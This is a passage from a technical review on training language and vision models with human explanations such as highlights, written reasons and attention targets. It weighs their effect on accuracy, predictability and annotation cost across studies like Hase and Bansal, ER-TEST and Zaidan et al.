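Hong and Roth gave their counterfactual simulation test to both people and language models, so their study is the most direct check on whether language models can stand in for people. The table shows how much the explanations helped the language models.

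| Predictor | Change in accuracy with a chain of thought | Change in accuracy with an explanation written after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model judge | +30.2 points | +31.5 points |
| Stronger model judge | +14.9 points | +15.6 points |

The people improved by only 2 points across both kinds of explanation. A developer who relied on either judge would have expected a benefit at least seven times as large.

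The comparison is inexact because the judges' figures are averages over explanations from three models, while the people saw only GPT-4's, on a subset of 50 questions. The judges also had to decide whether the original answer let them infer the answer to the altered question, whereas the people guessed every time. Part of the judges' gain may therefore come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. Even so, the difference is too large to treat a judge's gain as an estimate of the human gain.

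Which tests were informative also depended on the judge. On questions with added background facts, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, which left plenty of room for explanations to help. The stronger judge started at 62.7% and gained much less. A developer who used one judge to choose the test could end up with questions that reveal little about another judge, and perhaps little about people.

Joshi and colleagues tested their trained reasons on people, but measured only whether readers answered the questions correctly. Nobody has published a comparable human test of the reasoning from Hase and Potts or the rules from *Self-CTRL*.

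Such a test would need far fewer guesses than a training reward does. If training raised people's accuracy from 50% to 80%, about 40 independent guesses before training and 40 after would usually be enough to detect the improvement. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 77%, similar in size to the gain on generic questions, would take about 7,000 guesses before and 7,000 after. It is therefore easy to check the large gains on hints with human predictors, but hard to confirm the small gains on generic questions without relying on the language models whose reliability is in doubt.

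## When human reasons improve behaviour on new data

A developer collects reasons for a limited number of examples and wants them to change how the model behaves on new ones. The new examples may come from the same source, like tomorrow's email, or a different one, like another company's email. Most studies measure this change by accuracy, and their results conflict. Reasons raised accuracy in some experiments but not in others, and in one case random highlights worked about as well as highlights made by people. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the reasons contained information the model couldn't learn without them, and whether the training method let the model use it.

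### Target, input or prior

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, fit the different uses of human reasons into one framework. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given the inputs $X$ and their labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y)\;\propto\; p(Y \mid X, \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

$Y$ is the target, $X$ is the input, and $p(\theta)$ is the prior, which states how probable each set of parameters is before the labels are taken into account. A reason can enter the formula in any of these places:

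- As a target, the reason is something else the model must produce. Codella and colleagues' TED, which predicts a label together with an explanation, works this way.
- As an input, the reason is something the model reads before it answers. A person can write it on the spot, or a program can look up an old one or generate a new one.
- As a prior, the reason makes some parameters more probable than others. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues is an example. This use needs a rule that translates the reason into a preference between models, such as "a marked feature should have a gradient of zero".

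A model can often use the same information in more than one way. Suppose a support desk needs 2 minutes per paragraph to answer an ordinary email and 5 minutes per paragraph for a legal one. A note that an email is legal can be an input to a single formula, $2 \times \text{paragraphs} + 3 \times \text{legal} \times \text{paragraphs}$. It can also select between two formulas, one for each kind of email. Both approaches give the same answers.

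Hase and Bansal list several studies that used written reasons as training targets, and none found that this improved accuracy on the task. They find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task. If the reasons are inputs instead, a reason that someone writes for a new email often reveals the label, so the model may look more accurate because a person has in effect already classified the email.

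They therefore chose to retrieve old reasons. For a new input $x$, a search component finds the $k$ stored reasons that match it best, and a classifier answers once with each:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } k} p(y \mid x, e)\; p(e \mid x).$$

Suppose a customer asks the company to collect a kettle. The search gives a weight of 0.8 to a clerk's old note that order codes starting with K are rentals, and 0.2 to an unrelated note. The classifier gives "complaint" a probability of 0.1 given the rental note and 0.6 given the other. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20$, so the sorter does not file the email as a complaint. During training, the search never returns an example's own reason, because new emails will not have one.

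### A task that rewards explanations, and three that did not

Hase and Bansal first built an artificial task in which reasons ought to help. Each example is a list of 20 whole numbers that starts with a code, followed by a 1 or a 2. The code 962, for example, stands for the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second number in the list is 1, the label depends on whether the list contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the label depends on whether there are more 17s than 27s. The reason for each example consists of its code and the four numbers the code stands for. There were 500 codes, with ten training examples for each.

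RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, stayed below 65% accuracy without reasons. With retrieved reasons it exceeded 95%, and the best versions reached 98%. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples without adding reasons raised accuracy to only 87%, so on this task the reasons helped more than 45,000 extra labels. But when there were only a few codes, with hundreds of examples each, the model learned the rules from the labels and did as well as if it had been given them.

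The researchers then tried three real datasets. One was e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues' collection of explained sentence pairs. In the other two, TACRED and SemEval, the model's task is to identify how two things named in a sentence are related. Across nine combinations of dataset and training size, retrieved reasons changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 points, but no change was statistically significant. The margins of error ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 points, so a small benefit remains possible. By comparison, doubling the number of TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

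### Six preconditions

Hase and Bansal used the artificial task to derive six conditions for retrieved reasons to help. They suggest that the real datasets fail at least one, though their experiments can't show which. The email examples here are invented.

1. The model can infer something useful from the reason that it could not infer as well from the input alone. The note about K codes meets this condition. "The customer says the kettle is broken" does not, if the model can already read the complaint.
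2. An easily computed feature links a new input to the right reason. The order code does this for rentals. In the artificial task, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7% when the researchers removed the codes from the lists.
3. Reasons for some examples are relevant to others. The note about K codes applies to every rental. One reason in e-SNLI is "Not all babies are blonde", which would help with few other sentence pairs.
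4. The model knows how to interpret the reason, or can learn this from the data. A clerk's note that reads "K = R" is useless to a sorter that has no way to discover that R means rental.
5. The classifier is fairly good before the search component starts to learn. The search learns from whether the notes it finds improve the sorter's answers, and a sorter that guesses at random gives it nothing to learn from. Training both from the start failed.
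6. The search component is fairly good before the classifier starts to learn. If it returns notes about late parcels for rental emails, the sorter learns to ignore notes. An ordinary RoBERTa was no better as a starting point for the search than a network with random weights, while a version trained to compare sentences worked.

The conditions about the search component apply only to methods that search for reasons. New information, relevance to other examples and a workable interpretation also matter for penalties on attributions.

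Interpretation was the hardest condition to meet. In one test, the researchers made the two comparisons in each training list always agree, so that either could explain the label, and supplied a reason that named only the correct pair of numbers. The model still did not learn to rely on that pair over the other. Its accuracy was about 75%, the score it would get by answering "1" whenever either comparison supported that answer. This strategy is always right on the half of the test lists where the comparisons agree, and right half the time on the rest.

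This seems to contradict the two-feature example, in which a single mark was enough to make a model drop a spurious feature. But in that example, the gradient penalty determined how the mark affected training. RoBERTa received only two extra numbers at the end of a list of numbers, and had to learn from the labels how to use them. When both features always agree, a model that uses the reason incorrectly fits the labels as well as one that uses it correctly.

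Hase and Bansal expected better language models to learn from ordinary text how to interpret explanations. Current models follow written instructions far better than RoBERTa, so the failure may not apply to them. But Hase and Bansal also expected models to need explanations less as they learned more, which makes the condition about new information harder to meet.

### Highlights that leave out what the label needs

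A highlight can help a model ignore distracting words, even though it adds no new facts. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) measured this with BERT on three datasets, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. In MultiRC, a model reads a passage and decides whether an answer to a question about it is true. In FEVER, it checks a claim against text from Wikipedia.

On MultiRC, a trained model was 68% accurate when it read whole passages and 74% when it read only what people had highlighted. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed about 40% of the highlighted words, but adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

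Some highlights were harmful even when intact. For about a quarter of the MultiRC examples, the model gave the wrong answer when it read only the highlight, although it would have got 27% of these right from the whole passage. A FEVER example, the claim that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., shows how this can happen. According to the text, Legendary has belonged to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016, but the person's highlight leaves this out, which makes the claim harder to reject.

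To train on highlights, Carton and colleagues used a model in which an extractor picks out words and a predictor answers from them. The usual method penalizes the extractor equally for every word on which its choice differs from the person's. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of BERT trained only on labels and that of the best variant the researchers found.

| Dataset | Labels only | Usual highlight training | Best variant |
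|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

On MultiRC, the usual training raised the extractor's match with people's highlights from an F1 of 22.2 to 46.5, but the two-part model's accuracy barely changed (67.2% before and 67.0% after). A closer match to human highlights therefore does not guarantee a more accurate model.

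Three changes produced the best MultiRC result, a gain of 3 points over training on labels. Training now penalised missing a highlighted word five times as heavily as including an unnecessary one. The extractor chose whole sentences instead of single words. The predictor received the whole text, with tags on the chosen sentences, so it could recover from the extractor's omissions. This extractor found 78% of the words people had highlighted, although fewer than half the words it chose were highlighted ones. The experiment shows that omissions do more harm than extra words, a difference that is lost when the penalty counts them equally. It does not show that a close match to the highlights is harmful, because this extractor also matched them better overall, with an F1 of 57.1.

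The gains on MultiRC and FEVER were statistically significant, but the gain on e-SNLI was not. For MultiRC, the researchers picked the best of 72 variants, and the best of so many usually looks better than it would in a new test. They also tried ignoring the highlights from which the model could not reach the right answer, but this did not help on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other datasets.

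The tags also weaken the link between the highlights and the answer. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that reads the whole text can rely on any part of it. Someone who reads only the tagged sentences can't be sure those sentences led to the answer, so the most accurate version may not be the easiest to predict.

### Supervised attention on other sources

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) reports a clearer gain on e-SNLI, the dataset on which retrieval and highlight training both achieved little. The task in e-SNLI is natural language inference, which means judging how the second sentence of a pair relates to the first. In one pair, the first sentence describes a wet brown dog swimming towards the camera, and the second describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The person's explanation is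 that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, and from this the method marks "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

If $n$ is the number of words in the pair and $e_i$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, the target for the attention on word $i$ is $d_i = e_i / \sum_k e_k$. Training minimises

$$\text{label loss} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{hi}-d_i)^2,$$

where $a_{hi}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to word $i$. A head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel, and $H$ is the number of heads the method supervises. Suppose there are three marked words, so each has a target of one third. A head that gives each of them 0.1 and the full stop 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.65. If it gives each word 0.3 and the full stop 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01.

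Supervising three heads in BERT's top layer worked better than supervising all twelve, perhaps because heads have different functions. The table gives average accuracy over 25 training runs. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the targets so that they fell on arbitrary words.

| Test data | Labels only | Human explanations | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
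| Harder pairs from that source | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| MNLI, from other sources | 72.4% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| HANS, built to defeat simple rules of thumb | 56.8% | 58.4% | not reported |
| ANLI, written by people to be difficult | 31.8% | 31.4% | not reported |

The gains in the first three rows are small but statistically significant. The gain on HANS is significant only without a correction for the number of tests. HANS has two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%, and even 58.4% is not far above that. On ANLI, which has three labels, neither version did better than guessing.

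Accuracy gains on the training source don't always carry over to new data. Stacey and colleagues also tested a pipeline by Zhao and Vydiswaran that generates an explanation for each possible label. The pipeline raised accuracy on the training source by 1.0 point but lowered it on MNLI by 0.9.

The shuffled targets make the result more convincing because they show that it mattered which words people marked. Without supervision, BERT gave less than a quarter of its attention to the first sentence, and with all heads supervised it gave about half, so this shift alone could have explained the improvement. But when the researchers shuffled the targets within each sentence separately, which kept each sentence's total share of the target attention the same, accuracy fell below that of training on labels alone.

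This does not show that BERT came to rely on those words as much as its attention suggests. Ferreira and colleagues' model relied on such words less than its attention suggested. In Stacey's experiment, attention to the first sentence also increased in lower layers that received no supervision. That suggests a deeper change, but attention in those layers does not directly measure reliance either.

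### When random highlights work as well

When training on human reasons makes a model more accurate, the reasons themselves may not be the cause. Several researchers had trained models to answer questions about pictures using the parts that people had marked as relevant, and had reported impressive improvements. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human marks with random ones and got similar improvements. They concluded that the gains came from regularisation, which is any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their own method used no human marks and came close to the best results of the time.

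An invented example shows how random marks can help. Suppose 80% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green, and the proportions are reversed in the test pictures. A model that ignores the picture and always answers "yellow" scores 80% in training but 20% in the test. Suppose a penalty on the model's attributions, based on random marks, makes it answer "yellow" and "green" equally often, still ignoring the picture. Its test accuracy rises to 50%, although it has learned nothing about which parts of the picture matter.

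Shrestha and colleagues tested on VQA-CPv2, which resembles this example because its common answers differ between training and test. On such data, almost anything that makes a model rely less on the common training answers can look like better use of evidence.

To tell these effects apart, a study has to train three versions of the model: one on labels alone, one with the real reasons, and one with shuffled or random reasons. These irrelevant reasons should match the real ones in form and amount, and the researcher should tune the penalty separately for each version. If the real reasons beat labels alone but not the irrelevant reasons, regularisation is enough to explain the gain. If they beat both, their content probably helped. If they beat only the irrelevant reasons, that is weak evidence that their content helped, because irrelevant reasons can make a model's predictions worse.

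Stacey's result passes this test on three kinds of data. Erion and colleagues' gene experiment included a similar control. Carton and colleagues corrupted the highlights given to a trained model, which shows how much it depended on them, but their main training results include no comparison with shuffled highlights. Some of the 3-point gain on MultiRC could therefore come from the changes to the model's design.

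The results with random highlights do not show how much good highlights could help. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that, for many questions used in training and testing in this field, the model's description of the picture lacks the relevant information. In the training data for GQA, another set of questions about pictures, matching objects by their meaning gave an average of 2.6 relevant objects per question, while matching them by location gave 5.4, more than half of which were irrelevant. If the supposedly real highlights are partly noise, random highlights will look better by comparison than they should.

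### Larger models, more tests

Two studies from 2025 use larger language models and a wider range of test data. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (7 billion) to write a label followed by a reason. They tested the models on 19 datasets from outside the training source, covering inference, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries.

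The training reasons came from either e-SNLI, where people wrote them, or e-FEVER, where GPT-3 wrote them. The table shows OLMo's F1 after training on 128 examples per label from each dataset.

| Training data | Test data from the same source | Average of the 19 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, reasons by people | 86.0 | 55.7 |
| e-FEVER, reasons by GPT-3 | 69.2 | 63.2 |

One model performed better on other datasets despite doing worse on its own source. This is not evidence that GPT-3 writes more useful reasons than people do, because the e-FEVER texts are about three times as long and resemble the fact-checking tests more closely. Yang and colleagues also did not train comparison models on labels alone, so we can't tell from their results whether either set of reasons improved accuracy.

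Training on more explained examples is not always better. Models trained on 128 examples per label often did about as well on new data as models trained on the full set. After training on all of e-SNLI, OLMo correctly labelled a pair of sentences about the band Guns N' Roses, but its explanation was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard." On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated this version's explanations 0.41 on average, compared with 0.64 for the version trained on 128 examples per label.

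Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, did include models trained on labels alone. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task. They gave Hunyuan-turbo, a large commercial model, the correct label in each case and had it write roughly 250,000 reasons. People and fixed rules helped to remove faulty reasons. They trained versions of Qwen1.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

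Most ways of adding these reasons lowered accuracy on tasks the models had trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5% when trained on labels alone. Its average fell to 84.4% when it learned to write a reason after each label, and to 80.0% when it learned to write the reason first and also did so when answering.

One method did consistently better than training on labels alone. It averages the loss on the labels and the loss on the reasons separately, then adds the two averages. If a label has 2 tokens and its reason has 98, a single average over all the tokens gives the label only 2% of the weight, but two separate averages give it half. On familiar tasks, this method improved the smallest model by 3.6 points and the largest by 0.4.

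The researchers tested the method on new tasks by leaving one kind of task out of training and then evaluating the model on it. They did this for four kinds of task, with a single training run for each. The table shows the average of the four results.

| Parameters | Before training | Labels only | Labels and reasons | Gain from reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3% | 35.8% | 43.9% | 8.1 |
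| 1.8 billion | 40.7% | 58.0% | 62.2% | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 1.1 |

Labels account for 11.2 points of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement and reasons for 1.1. A difference as small as 1.1 points, from single runs, could be chance. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model matched a model ten times its size that had not had this training. The larger model's average was still higher, at 78.0%. The smaller model beat it on two of the four tasks, but training on labels alone was enough to win one of them.

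The gain for the smallest model is too large to dismiss so easily, but it shows that a small model can learn from a large model's explanations, not that it can learn from people's. The comparison with training on labels alone also can't show whether the gain came from the content of the reasons or from training on more text.

### Conditions for better accuracy

Reasons help most when the model lacks something they contain. The artificial number task showed this directly, and the effect of model size fits the same explanation. In Shi's experiment, the gain shrank from 8.1 points to 1.1 as the models grew. This is only partly because stronger models make fewer errors and so have less room to improve. The reasons also removed a smaller share of the errors, about 13% for the smallest model and 4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Stacey and colleagues saw a similar decline when they replaced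 BERT with a stronger model, DeBERTa. Human explanations removed about 4% of BERT's errors on data from the original source but only about 1% of DeBERTa's, whose accuracy rose from 92.6% to 92.7%.

A second condition is that training turns the reason into something the model can use. A penalty uses a fixed formula for this, while a model that reads reasons must already be able to interpret them or learn from examples what they mean. The reason also has to cover the evidence the label depends on, since on MultiRC leaving out evidence did more harm than including extra words. If the model learns to write reasons, long ones must not outweigh the labels in training.

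These conditions come from different tasks and methods, and no experiment has tested them together. They also concern only accuracy.

### Better accuracy is not better prediction

None of these studies asked people to predict a model's outputs on new data. Yang's study came closest. It showed 468 crowdworkers the correct label with each explanation and asked them whether the explanation justified the label, but it included only cases the model had got right. The people in Shi's study compared the quality of explanations. Neither result shows whether someone could have predicted the model's answer, especially when it was wrong.

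A model can become more accurate but less predictable. In HANS, the second sentence follows from the first in half the pairs, and many of the other pairs are designed to look as if it does. Suppose BERT's only errors are answering "follows" when it should not. Someone who knows this can predict "follows" every time. With BERT's accuracy at 56.8%, that prediction would be right 93.2% of the time. After training on human explanations raised accuracy to 58.4%, it would be right only 91.6% of the time. The model would be slightly harder to predict, unless the person also learned which pairs it now gets right.

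Hase and Potts measured prediction on new data, but their predictors were language models, and the gains from training on hints did not extend to generic questions. To test the methods in this section, a researcher could use the three versions of a model that a controlled study already needs, one trained on labels alone, one on real reasons and one on irrelevant reasons. People would then guess each version's outputs on data from a new source, with half the cases chosen from that version's errors. If they guessed best for the version trained on real reasons, its errors would have become easier to foresee.

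## What human reasons cost to collect, and when they pay

A company that wants a better email sorter can pay its clerks to label more emails, or to label fewer and mark their reasons for each label. Collecting reasons is worth the money only if it improves the sorter more than plain labels collected in the same time would.

Write $t_L$ for the time it takes to label one example and $t_R$ for the extra time it takes to add a reason. If annotators label $n$ examples and give reasons for $m$ of them, a time budget $B$ allows

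$$n\,t_L + m\,t_R = B, \qquad 0 \le m \le n.$$

Within the budget, annotators can produce $B/t_L$ labels if they give no reasons, or $B/(t_L+t_R)$ if they give a reason for every label, which is half as many if a reason takes as long as a label. To find the best mix, a developer also needs to know how accurate a model becomes with each pair of $n$ and $m$ that fits the budget, but few studies have measured both time and accuracy.

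### Highlights on film reviews

The claim that reasons save annotators' time goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of them highlighted the phrases that justified the label in 1,800 film reviews, about 8.6 phrases per review. For each phrase, a program made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original:

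$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu.$$

Here $w$ is the list of word weights, $x$ is the review, $v$ is the copy, and $y$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin $\mu$ sets how much confidence the classifier should lose, and training can break the rule with a penalty. The classifier should become less sure because these copies lack words that should matter, whereas CAIPI's counterexamples change words that should not matter and keep the label.

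With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. To measure how much time highlighting adds, the researchers timed two paid students and two of themselves on 150 reviews from the same collection. The first student took 62 seconds to label a review and about 99 to label and highlight it, while the second took 28 and about 124. The table combines these times with the accuracy figures.

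| Reviews labelled | Reviews highlighted | Accuracy | Hours at the first student's speed | Hours at the second student's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 14 | 6 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 18 | 17 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 22 | 28 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 28 | 12 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7% | 36 | 34 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2% | 44 | 55 |

Labelling 800 reviews and highlighting 400 of them gives slightly better accuracy than labelling 1,600. It takes 10 hours less at the first student's speed, but 5 hours more at the second student's. The combination takes less time when $800\,t_L + 400\,t_R < 1600\,t_L$, that is, when highlighting a review adds less than twice the time needed to label it. Highlighting added 0.6 times the labelling time for the first student, 0.9 and 1.4 times for the two researchers, and 3.5 times for the second student.

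The difference between 89.2% and 88.5% is one or two reviews in a test set of 200, and Zaidan and colleagues did not test whether that particular difference was significant. The accuracy figures are based on one person's highlights, but the times are from other people. The first student was fast partly because she marked only five phrases per review. Marking so few may not matter much, because randomly discarding some of the phrases in every review had about the same effect as leaving some reviews without highlights.

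The table also shows diminishing returns. Highlighting the first half of the 800 reviews added 2.3 points, and highlighting the second half added 0.1. At any training size up to 1,200 reviews, highlights on 200 of them gave a significant improvement. A developer therefore rarely needs reasons for every example. Reasons can also be the only annotation left to add. The whole collection had 2,000 reviews, so once annotators had labelled them all, more labels would have required more films.

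Highlighting evidence and choosing a label together took less time than doing them separately, because an annotator has to find some of the evidence before she can choose a label. Zaidan and colleagues expected highlighting to add less time on most other tasks, since few require eight or nine highlights for a single yes-or-no label.

### Annotators who mark different words

The four annotators agreed with one another on 92% to 97% of the labels but much less on the reasons. The most thorough annotator, one of the researchers, marked 11.4 phrases per review, more than twice as many as the first student. Only 40% of his phrases overlapped even partly with one of the student's. Two annotators also used the same words to justify opposite labels. One counted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and the other marked part of it as criticism.

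In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) trained a model to learn these differences. It estimates how a particular annotator chooses what to highlight, so an unmarked phrase counts for less if the annotator was hasty than if the annotator was thorough. *Modeling Annotators* reports significant accuracy gains with each annotator's highlights.

Disagreement is a problem for predictability even if accuracy rises. Training a sorter on one clerk's marks brings its behaviour closer to what she expects, but a colleague who looks for other evidence may find it no easier to predict. Collecting several people's marks for each example would show where they agree, but it would multiply $t_R$ by the number of people.

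Hartmann and Sonntag cite Chenhao Tan's warning that a correct label does not guarantee a valid reason, because explaining a decision takes deeper knowledge than making it. This is one reason to use experts, whose pay adds to the budget. Their pay changes the best mix of labels and reasons only when different people supply the two, since one person's wage makes both more expensive. For example, a hospital may already have a diagnosis for every X-ray in its records, so labels cost nothing and the whole budget goes to the radiologist who explains the diagnoses.

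### Highlights tested on new sources

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether human highlights are worth collecting when the test data come from a new source. They trained BigBird-Base, a language model that can read long texts, to judge whether short film reviews were positive. During training, they penalized differences between the model's attributions and the human highlights. They calculated each word's attribution by multiplying its gradient by its input value.

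The team compared two kinds of reason. The first came from people, who had highlighted the evidence in every training review. The second came from a program that marked every word found in published lists of positive and negative words. Such a list is a rule for the whole task, so nobody has to read the training examples. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. For the last column, people edited reviews to change their meaning, and the model got credit for a review only if it judged the original and every edited version correctly.

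| Training | Short film reviews (same source) | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews | Edited reviews, all versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| Highlights on each example | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Word lists | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 83.5% |

Highlights helped on new sources but not on the original one, so a developer who tested only on the original source would have missed their benefit. The free word lists helped as much as the highlights on new sources. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the lists contain general knowledge about sentiment, while the highlights are partly specific to the short reviews.

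The lists did worse on sentences written to test single skills, such as handling negation or typing errors. The researchers tried six ways of training on the lists, and only one had a lower average failure rate than training on labels alone. A list marks "good" even in "not good", whereas a person reading the sentence can also mark "not".

The gains also depend on how the penalty measures the mismatch. Penalising the absolute difference gave the figures above. A looser penalty, which only requires marked words to outrank unmarked ones, reduced accuracy on long film reviews to 84.5%, below training on labels alone, though the labels-only result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 6.8 points). None of these comparisons used shuffled highlights, so some of the benefit may come from regularisation.

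A second task gives more reason for caution. When a model was trained on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the same penalty raised its F1 on MNLI, a dataset from other sources, from 46.2 to 52.4, but 46.2 is a very low starting point. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a model on e-SNLI without human highlights, and it scored 74.8 on MNLI. With highlights, and with extra penalties meant to make its explanations faithful, it scored 74.1. Its accuracy on HANS, the test set designed so that rules of thumb fail, fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. Highlights seem to help most when a model would otherwise do badly on the new source.

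The *REFER* model marks certain words as most important, and after training on highlights those words accounted for more of its output on both new sources. This could help an observer predict the output, but the link was weaker on errors, which are the hardest outputs to foresee. When the model was given only the words it had marked, its fit to the correct label worsened by about 0.05 on cases it had got right and 0.16 on cases it had got wrong.

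### Which examples to annotate, and how many

People cannot always highlight every training review, so *ER-TEST* also tested training with highlights on only 5%, 15% or 50% of them. It compared five ways of choosing which reviews to highlight. The table shows three of these, with accuracy averaged over the three new sources.

| Share of reviews with highlights | Random choice | Reviews the model is least confident about | Reviews where no word has a high attribution |
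|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The average was 90.9% with no highlights and 94.0% with highlights on every review. The best rule for choosing reviews picked those on which the model did not rely strongly on any word, and it matched the full set with 5% of the highlights. Picking the reviews on which the model's confidence was lowest, a common choice when annotators supply labels, was sometimes harmful.

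Strangely, 5% did better than 50% in most of these comparisons, and Joshi and colleagues do not explain why. Some of the pattern may be chance, because there were only three runs each and the results differed widely between runs. On the sentences that test single skills, no partial set of highlights improved on labels alone, regardless of the rule used to choose it. A developer can try a small set first, but its result may not predict the result of a larger one.

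*REFER* found a different pattern when the goal was for the model to choose the same words people highlighted. The match barely changed until 10% of the examples had highlights, and highlighting half the examples worked as well as highlighting all of them. Task performance fell as the share of examples with highlights rose.

### Thirty minutes against a day

To compare highlights with labels directly, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowdworkers on 200 short reviews. On average, labeling a review took 141 seconds, highlighting a review with a known label took 110 seconds, and doing both together took 263 seconds. Unlike Zaidan's annotators, the crowdworkers saved no time by doing both at once. With $t_L = 141$ and $t_R = 263 - 141 = 122$, 48 hours of annotation yields about 1,229 labels or 657 labels with highlights.

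The researchers started with 1,000 labelled reviews and compared three ways to spend between 10 minutes and 48 hours: labelling new reviews, adding highlights to the reviews they already had, or labelling and highlighting new reviews. They report that 30 minutes of adding highlights to existing reviews gave about the same accuracy on the unseen datasets as 24 hours of either alternative. Half an hour is enough to highlight only 16 reviews, while a day is enough to label 615 new ones. This would be a 48-fold saving in time.

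The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because neither 30 minutes of highlights nor 24 hours of labels helped much on the edited reviews. The model got 71.8% of them right in all versions before any extra annotation, 72.2% after the highlights, and 71.6% after the labels. At 48 hours, the figure was 77.1% with labels, 78.7% with labels and highlights, and only 73.4% with highlights alone.

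Annotators who only added highlights would also finish the original 1,000 reviews in about 31 hours, leaving the last 17 hours of that budget unused. Joshi and colleagues conclude that adding highlights to existing labels suits small budgets and that adding new examples suits large ones. The evidence for their advice on large budgets is stronger than the evidence for their advice on small ones.

### The price of other signals

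Annotators' speed varies so much between tasks that a time from one study is a poor estimate for another. The crowdworkers took 141 seconds to label a short review, while the paid students labelled whole reviews in 28 to 62 seconds. *Learning What Matters* (2025) uses 10.3 seconds for an image with four or five questions and answers.

The table lists what a developer has to pay for with each kind of signal. The times for loops and quizzes come from Kulesza et al. and Lage et al., and the counts for concepts and steps come from Koh et al. and Lightman et al.

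| Signal | Human effort | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights, long film review | 34 to 145 seconds on top of the label | Works for any later model |
| Concept labels | 10 per knee X-ray, 112 per bird photograph | Works for any later model with the same concepts |
| Step labels | About 11 per mathematics solution | Describes one model's solutions, but can train a checker for others |
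| Corrections in a loop | About 17 seconds per label or word change | Depends on what the first model got wrong |
| Simulation quiz | About 31 seconds per guess, 72 guesses per decision tree | Measures one model only |

A full set of concept labels for the 11,788 bird photographs has 1.3 million entries. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so 22,400 entries would have been enough, but this made some labels wrong for individual photographs. The people who supply labels do not always have to be experts. In *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, users who could not identify what a picture showed could still click on its parts and answer yes-or-no questions about it.

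Step labels usually require someone who can follow the mathematics. Assuming ten seconds per label, the 800,000 labels in Lightman's study would take about 2,200 hours. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to stop at the first mistake, which avoids spending time on steps that follow from it.

People who only labelled messages took about 10 seconds for each, while people in the loop took 17 seconds per action, including the time they spent reading explanations. Whether labelling or the loop was the better use of half an hour depended on how many words the classifier could use.

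Quizzes are the least reusable, because a guess about a model's output is out of date as soon as training changes that model. Highlights describe the task, so they stay useful when the model changes. *ER-TEST*, for example, used long film reviews from Zaidan and Eisner's work as one of its test sets. At the crowdworkers' speed, one tree takes about 37 minutes of human time, and a search over ten trees takes more than six hours. But quizzes measure predictability directly, which no number of highlights can do.

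### Rules and selection

Word lists are one example of a rule that takes little effort to write and covers a whole task. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies the same idea to concepts. A user looks at the concepts a bird classifier relies on and marks the ones that should not count, such as "beach" or "grass". The classifier's scores for those concepts then become labels for the entire training set. Marking a concept takes a few seconds, however many photographs there are. But the labels are only as good as the scores. If the "beach" score also responds to pale feathers, the correction will train the model to rely less on those too.

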